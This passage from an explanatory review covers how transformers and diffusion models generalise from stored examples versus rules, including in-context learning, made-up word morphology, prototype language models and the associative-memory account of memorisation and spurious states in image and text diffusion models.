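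Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used a simple test to compare the two sources. Suppose red circles and red squares are called "dax" and blue squares are called "wug". Someone who follows the simplest rule, that colour determines the name, will call a blue circle a "wug". Someone who compares whole examples will be torn between the two names, because a blue circle has the shape of one dax and the colour of the wug.

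Small transformers that learned such examples during training always followed the rule. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the transformers chose each name about equally often. However, a language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule when the examples were in its prompt, while one with a billion hardly did. Small transformers also learned to follow rules in the prompt after training on problems that required it, so the difference between learning from training and learning from a prompt is not fixed.

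This test shows which features a model relies on, but not what it has stored. An exemplar model that puts all its attention weight on colour would also classify the blue circle as a wug.

How often each example appears in training also influences whether a learner uses memory or the prompt. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, showed people a picture inside a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, and asked them for the right number. People could memorise the number for each picture, or find the same picture in the ring and count three places clockwise. When all the pictures were equally common in training, people got 86 per cent right with new pictures, but 7 per cent when they had to rely on memory. When a few pictures dominated the training, they got 17 per cent right with new pictures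 and 97 per cent from memory. Transformers showed the same trade-off. People also learned better when the varied examples came early, but transformers did not.

### Rules and resemblance in made-up words

Made-up words are a good test of what a model has learned from its training text, because it can't have memorised them. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-J, whose training text is public, turns made-up adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity", as in "availability", or "-ness", as in "selfishness". They fitted a rule-learning model and an exemplar model, the generalized context model, to the same text and compared their choices with GPT-J's.

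Adjectives in "-able" and "-ish" follow such regular patterns that the exemplar and rule models matched GPT-J equally well. For less regular adjectives in "-ous", such as "momogorous", the best exemplar model agreed with GPT-J 70 per cent of the time and the best rule model 66 per cent. For "-ive" the figures were 69 and 66 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. GPT-J was also more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even when both followed a regular pattern, which a rule that ignores individual words would not predict.

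Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J uses analogy with stored examples rather than rules. The effect of frequency is good evidence that GPT-J retains information about particular words. But the exemplar model failed to predict about 30 per cent of GPT-J's choices for the irregular endings. Even a perfect match would not show that GPT-J stores words separately, since Ashby and Rosedahl's network uses running totals to make the same predictions as an exemplar model.

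People generalised differently from GPT-J. The exemplar model matched 22 English speakers best when it counted each known word once, but it matched GPT-J best when it counted every occurrence. GPT-J made the same choice as most people on 63 per cent of the "-ive" words and 50 per cent of the "-ous" words. The newer GPT-4 did so on only 44 and 40 per cent. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) also finds a clear contrast between people and language models in how they generalise a new verb. People readily used the relation between active and passive sentences to do this, even when they attached no meaning to the verb.

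### The same facts in two places

Facts in a prompt are often easier for a model to use than the same facts in its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either put made-up facts in the prompt or used them to fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change.

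In one test, each fact gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description. After fine-tuning on these facts, the model almost never chose the right name when given only the description. With all the facts in the prompt instead, it was nearly always right. Using the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning when the model had to draw a conclusion from two statements, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon".

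A larger test used 110 categories with invented names. For some of them, the model learned only which broader category they belonged to, as if someone had told it only that dogs are mammals. It then had to infer their other properties from what it had learned about the broader category. This remained difficult, and putting the facts in the prompt hardly helped. A model that uses its prompt flexibly may therefore still fail to apply general knowledge to a new category.

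Chan and colleagues found that models generalize by rules from information stored in their weights, while Lampinen and colleagues found that models generalize narrowly from such information. The results are compatible because the rule in the first study relied on one feature, which is much simpler than reversing a statement or combining two statements, as the second study required.

### Copying the nearest example or combining definitions

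In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed prompts in which following a rule and copying the nearest example give different answers. One prompt defines four endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives three example combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and ends with "big many wug" for the model to translate. A model that combines the definitions will answer "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the nearest example will answer "wug-or-um".

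Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the combined one and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, because Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined. The researchers also blocked the models' attention to different parts of the prompt. In the Pythia models, which copied, blocking the ending of the nearest example had about twice as much effect as blocking the word "many". In models that combined, blocking "many" had several times as much effect as blocking the ending.

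Yang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. At first, the nearest example influenced its answers more than the requested word did. The requested word became the stronger influence between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, but accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. At about 3.6 trillion, the model could write the correct answer without seeing any choices. In this task, the model copied examples before it learned the general pattern, the reverse of the order Jian and Manning reported for verbs.

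Models can learn to combine definitions, but what they learn may be narrow. Yang and colleagues replaced 3 per cent of the text in one model's further training with documents that defined endings and asked about them. Within 50 million tokens, the model's tendency to copy had almost disappeared. Similar training helped five larger models on this task but did not reliably help them on other tests of combining rules. Discouraging a model from attending to the nearest ending wasn't enough to make it write the correct answer.

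### Predicting words with prototypes

All these experiments use a model's answers or internal activity to infer how it generalises. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead built prototypes into the model, so anyone can see which ones contribute to a prediction. Their design, PRISM, has many prototypes, each summarising a group of similar contexts in the training text.

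An ordinary transformer turns the text so far into a list of numbers, z, called its hidden state. It then uses a table of weights, W, to turn z into a score for every possible next token. PRISM adds three steps in between:

1. It compares z with every prototype and keeps only the few that match best.
2. It adds these prototypes together, each weighted by its similarity to z.
3. It calculates the residual, r, which is the difference between z and this sum.

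If p₁, p₂ and so on are the active prototypes and a₁, a₂ and so on are their similarities to z, the scores are

Wz = a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + … + Wr

Each term shows how much one prototype raises or lowers each token's score. This resembles the echo in MINERVA 2, but the memories combined here are already summaries of many contexts.

PRISM learns to predict the next token and to keep the residual small. Training also pulls each prototype towards a hidden state from real text, and each hidden state towards a prototype. In the larger experiments, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real hidden state was typically between 0.94 and 1. The prototypes don't have to equal any single example, because the same context can have many plausible next words. In a sentence about fixing something, the word after "a little" could be "help", "glue" or "patience".

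Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens. The models' average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points lower than that of matching ordinary models, and sometimes higher. Tracing a prediction back to training text was about 500 times faster than with earlier methods that used the same amount of memory. Suppressing a prototype could also remove an unwanted behaviour without measurably reducing the quality of the models' text.

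This good performance doesn't show that prototypes are enough to predict language, because the residual adds back whatever the prototypes miss. The total score is still Wz, as in an ordinary transformer. PRISM relies on prototypes only to the extent that the residual contributes little. The transformer's earlier layers also have to produce hidden states in which similar contexts are close together, much as the earlier layers of an image network make it possible to sort pictures by class means.

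Ley and colleagues also fitted prototypes to an ordinary, already-trained language model. The prototypes described its predictions usefully, but they were clearest when the whole model was trained with them from the start. We can therefore partly describe an ordinary model's hidden states as mixtures of typical contexts, but the model may not use those mixtures to make its predictions. Ley and colleagues point out that models that predict text about equally well can work in very different ways.

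## When does an image generator copy, blend or generalise from its examples?

Ley and colleagues designed PRISM to make its prototypes visible. Researchers can see the role of the examples more directly in diffusion models, which many image generators use. A diffusion model that fitted its training images perfectly would follow a formula containing only those images and a noise setting, and the same formula describes a kind of memory.

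### Memory as a landscape

An associative memory network can restore a whole item from a cue, which may be part of the item or a damaged copy. In John Hopfield's 1982 version, each state of the network has an energy, and the stored items are low points. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares recall to a ball rolling downhill. The cue sets where the ball starts, and the memory is where it stops. All the starting points that lead to the same low point form its basin.

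Such a network can recall a pattern it never stored. In the MINERVA 2 example, the prototype is +1 on all seven features, and each of the three traces has −1 on a different feature. The network updates one feature at a time, setting it to the sign of a weighted sum of the traces' values for that feature. Each trace's weight is the number of other features on which it matches the network's current state, minus the number on which it doesn't.

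Suppose the network starts at trace 1, which has −1 on the first pattern feature. Trace 1 matches the current state on all six other features, so it contributes 6 votes for −1. Traces 2 and 3 each match on five and mismatch on one, so they contribute 4 votes each for +1. The feature changes to +1 by 8 votes to 6, which turns the state into the prototype, and no later vote changes that state. The network also settles on the prototype if it starts at either of the other two traces.

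Physicists call the prototype here a spurious state because it is stable but matches none of the stored items. For decades they treated such states as faults, and in 1983 Hopfield and colleagues proposed an "unlearning" procedure to raise the states' energy.

Squaring the votes reverses the result. Trace 1 now has 36 votes against 32 for the other two combined, so it is stable and the prototype is not. Networks with steeper voting rules like this are called dense associative memories, and they can store far more patterns. Pham (2026) explains in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that Hopfield's network can store about 0.14 random patterns per unit, or about 140 in a network of 1,000 units. With squared votes, the limit grows with the square of the number of units.

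When Hopfield's network is given more random patterns than it can hold, it loses all of them at once. The result can be different when the patterns resemble one another. Pham cites 2025 work by Kalaj and colleagues in which an overloaded network formed new low points near examples it had never stored, while the stored examples remained retrievable.

### The formula that the two systems share

Researchers train a diffusion model to predict the random noise they have added to images, which ranges from a slight amount to so much that nothing of the image remains. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

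*In search of dispersed memories* had earlier interpreted diffusion models as associative memories. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) develop this comparison in *Memorization to Generalization*. They treat training as storing images in memory and generation as trying to recall one, so generating a new image counts as a failed recall.

Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the training images, each written as a list of pixel values, and let x be the image that the model is working on. If the network had learned its task perfectly for these images, it would follow the slope of this energy:

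E(x) = −(1/β) log(e^(−β|x − m₁|²) + e^(−β|x − m₂|²) + …)

Here |x − m₁|² is the squared distance between x and the first training image, and β sets the sharpness. In a diffusion model, β is 1 divided by twice the noise variance, so it rises as the noise falls. A dense associative memory can have exactly the same energy, usually with β fixed at a high value.

The sum inside the logarithm is the summed similarity of the exemplar model, in the version that squares the distance. The energy is therefore lowest where summed similarity is highest. At any low point the slope is zero, which gives

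x = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

where each weight w is that image's similarity to x divided by the total similarity. Calculating the right-hand side and using the result as the new x, again and again, leads downhill to a low point. MINERVA 2 reuses its echo as a cue in much the same way.

If all the training images have the same |m|², the weights depend only on x · m, the sum of the products of corresponding pixels. The rule then has the same form as attention in transformers, a connection Pham credits to Ramsauer and colleagues (2021). A transformer can use one list of numbers to match an item and another to represent it in the blend, but here the same list does both.

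### Two memories and one setting

The smallest case has one pixel and two memories, at +1 and −1. The difference between their weights is tanh(2βx), where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to +1 in an S-shaped curve. So the low points must satisfy

x = tanh(2βx)

| β | Variance of the noise | Low points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.66 and +0.66 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.96 and +0.96 |
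| 2 | 0.25 | −0.999 and +0.999 |

Up to a β of 0.5, the only low point is 0, the average of the two memories. Above 0.5, the average becomes a peak between two low points, which move closer to the memories as β rises. The same two memories can therefore produce either a blend or two separate items, depending only on β. With more memories, an intermediate β can produce several partial averages, one for each group of similar items, like the groups in the varying-abstraction model.

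A diffusion model passes through all these settings while it makes one image. At first the noise is strong and the landscape has a single basin around the average of the training set. As the noise falls, the basin splits, and by the end each training image has its own basin. Krotov and colleagues point out that the final low points must therefore be the training images.

A perfect diffusion model would thus blend examples only in its intermediate steps and would end with a copy of one. If a real model produces something new, either it stopped while some noise remained or its network did not learn the formula exactly. Pham acknowledges that the theory describes an idealised network, so experiments must test whether ordinary networks also have spurious states.

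### Counting duplicates

Pham and colleagues trained diffusion models on four collections of images, using 38 training sets of different sizes for each collection. The smallest sets had two images. From each model they then generated four times as many images as it had trained on, and sorted them by looking for near-duplicates:

- A memorised image closely matches a training image.
- A spurious image closely matches another generated image but no training image.
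- A generalised image closely matches neither.

If an image lies at the bottom of a basin in the landscape, the model should reach it repeatedly from different starting noise, but on a flat surface the model will almost never stop at exactly the same point twice.

Models with small training sets mostly produced copies. Pham's thesis gives the approximate training set sizes at which copying began to decline and then levelled off.

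| Collection | Images available | Copying begins to decline | Copying levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Clothing | 60,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Small colour photographs | 50,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Churches | 126,227 | 2,000 | 16,000 |

Spurious images appeared mainly at intermediate training set sizes. For the colour photographs, they peaked at about 4 per cent of the generated images when the network was trained on 5,862 images. For a smaller network, with 8.9 million weights instead of 35.7 million, the peak came at 2,568 training images, as one would expect if it could store fewer memories.

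The 4 per cent figure rose to about 6 per cent when the researchers generated twice as many images, because a larger sample has more chances to include a duplicate. Some images that count as generalised may therefore lie in basins that the model seldom reaches.

Pham and colleagues also measured the basins directly, by testing how much noise they could add to an image before the model failed to recover it. Memorised images could usually be recovered from the most noise, followed by spurious ones, while generalised images had almost no basin. The curvature of the landscape distinguished the three kinds less consistently. They separated fairly well for digits and churches but overlapped heavily for the colour photographs.

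The training set of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, is too large for this kind of count, so Pham and colleagues examined a few hand-picked prompts. Some of the resulting images were exact copies of a training image and lay in sharply curved basins. Others differed from a training image in details such as the pattern of a rug or the colour of the curtains, and lay in less curved basins. These cases suggest that spurious states also occur in large models, but don't show how common those states are.

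### A shirt with one sleeve

The clothing collection contains many shirts with two sleeves and many with none. One model generated a shirt with one sleeve. This shirt appeared more than once among the generated images but never in the training set, so it counted as spurious.

The shirt looks like a combination of parts, with one complete sleeve. It is not a blend in Galton's sense, because averaging the pixels of a shirt with sleeves and one without, as in his composite photographs, would give two faint sleeves.

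Pham and colleagues distinguish spurious states from mixtures of memories. A spurious state is any stable result that matches no stored item, however it arose. They do not claim that the spurious states they found are mixtures, and they leave open how the network builds them. They are less careful elsewhere. Pham writes in the thesis abstract that spurious states "blend stored samples", and an earlier workshop version of *Memorization to Generalization* notes that spurious states in Hopfield's network are often mixtures. Pham also does not claim that spurious states cause generalisation. The states appear as generalisation begins, but both could result from a memory that is too full.

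### From points to a surface

Pham and colleagues trained models on points from a circle of radius 1. Each "image" had only two numbers, so they could see the whole landscape. With two training points, the model reproduced them. With nine, some of the landscape's low points lay where there was no training point. With 1,000, the generated points lay close to the circle all the way round.

With infinitely many training points and a high β, the energy is approximately

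E = (R − 1)²

where R is the distance from the centre. Direction does not appear in the formula, so every point on the circle is equally low. The model has no reason to prefer the places where it saw examples.

This is more than a collection of averages. The average of all the points is the centre of the circle, which is unlike any of them. When β is 1 or less, the exact formula's only low point is at the centre, but when β is 20, its low points form a ring with a radius of about 0.99.

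Averaging neighbours gets closer to the true circle as examples accumulate. If nine points were evenly spaced, the midpoint between two neighbours would be 0.94 from the centre, visibly inside the circle. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, the midpoint would be practically on it. Blending can therefore fill the gaps between examples if the examples are dense enough. As with the bus fares, though, a weighted average still can't go beyond the range of the examples.

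Real images have thousands of dimensions, so even a large training set leaves wide gaps between examples. The average of two neighbouring photographs may therefore look like a double exposure. Something besides averaging must keep the generated images looking like photographs.

### Damaged sentences

Pham's thesis extends the comparison to text. Its models are also diffusion models, unlike GPT-2, which generates one token after another. Training replaces some tokens in a passage with random ones. The network has to assess every position because the replaced tokens aren't marked. To generate text, it starts from random tokens and revises them repeatedly.

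Pham and colleagues trained 54 models at each of three sizes, from about 24 million to 384 million weights. The training data ranged from 0.01 per cent of a large text collection to all of it. They then damaged passages and counted how many of the damaged tokens each model restored.

With little training text, the models restored training passages perfectly but failed on new ones. They often changed even the undamaged tokens of a new passage. With more text, they got worse at restoring training passages and better at restoring new ones, until they restored both at the same rate. Larger models needed more text to reach that point.

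As Pham points out, a model could restore a word by predicting it from the context, so equal rates do not prove that each new passage has its own basin. The count also underestimates how well the models restore damaged passages, because it treats any wording other than the original as a failure, even if it makes sense.

A model can copy and invent in the same passage. In one example, a model trained on all the text kept some of the original words and changed others to make a new sentence. Even models that no longer memorised still predicted some tokens with near certainty. Pham suspects that these belong to fixed grammatical patterns, common function words and idioms, but has not tested this.

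### Why don't generators simply copy?

The theory of associative memory explains why copying should stop when memory is full, but not what replaces it. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) sort the existing explanations into three groups: limits on the network's capacity, effects of the training procedure, and biases built into the network's design. They argue that researchers should now study what a model learns before it starts to memorise.

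A bias towards local detail could explain the one-sleeved shirt. Pham describes a proposal by Kamb and Ganguli that a diffusion model assembles new images from pieces of different training images. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) describes models of this kind, in which each pixel depends only on its own neighbourhood. For each pixel, the model weights the training images by how well they match that neighbourhood, rather than the whole picture.

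Suppose a training set has one shirt with two sleeves and one with none, and the left and right halves of the image don't influence each other. The model can then produce four shirts, two of which have one sleeve. With ten independent regions, two training images would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Real neighbourhoods overlap, which rules out many combinations but also helps the pieces fit together. On this account, the model still works from examples, recombining them piece by piece.

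Training time offers another explanation. Pham cites work by Bonnaire and colleagues (2025), who found that a model starts to produce good images after about the same amount of training whatever the size of its training set. Memorisation starts later, and the delay grows in proportion to the number of training images. If training stops between these two times, the model will produce good images that are not copies.

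The duplicate counts come from models that, within each collection, trained for the same number of steps whatever the size of the training set. For the colour photographs, this was 500,000 steps of 128 images, or 64 million views. Training therefore used each image about 32,000 times in a set of 2,000, but only 4,000 times in a set of 16,000. Copying may have declined partly because each image was repeated less often, and not only because the models' memory was full. Pham leaves the effect of training time on spurious states to later work.

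Memorising is also different from overfitting, where a model removes noise better from its training images than from new ones. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) cites evidence that a model can overfit and still generate new images.

*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared two models trained on separate sets of celebrity faces. During training, their outputs began to diverge, each towards its own training faces, before either model got worse at removing noise from new faces. A generated face can therefore depend more on the particular people in the training set than on what faces have in common, even if it duplicates none of them.
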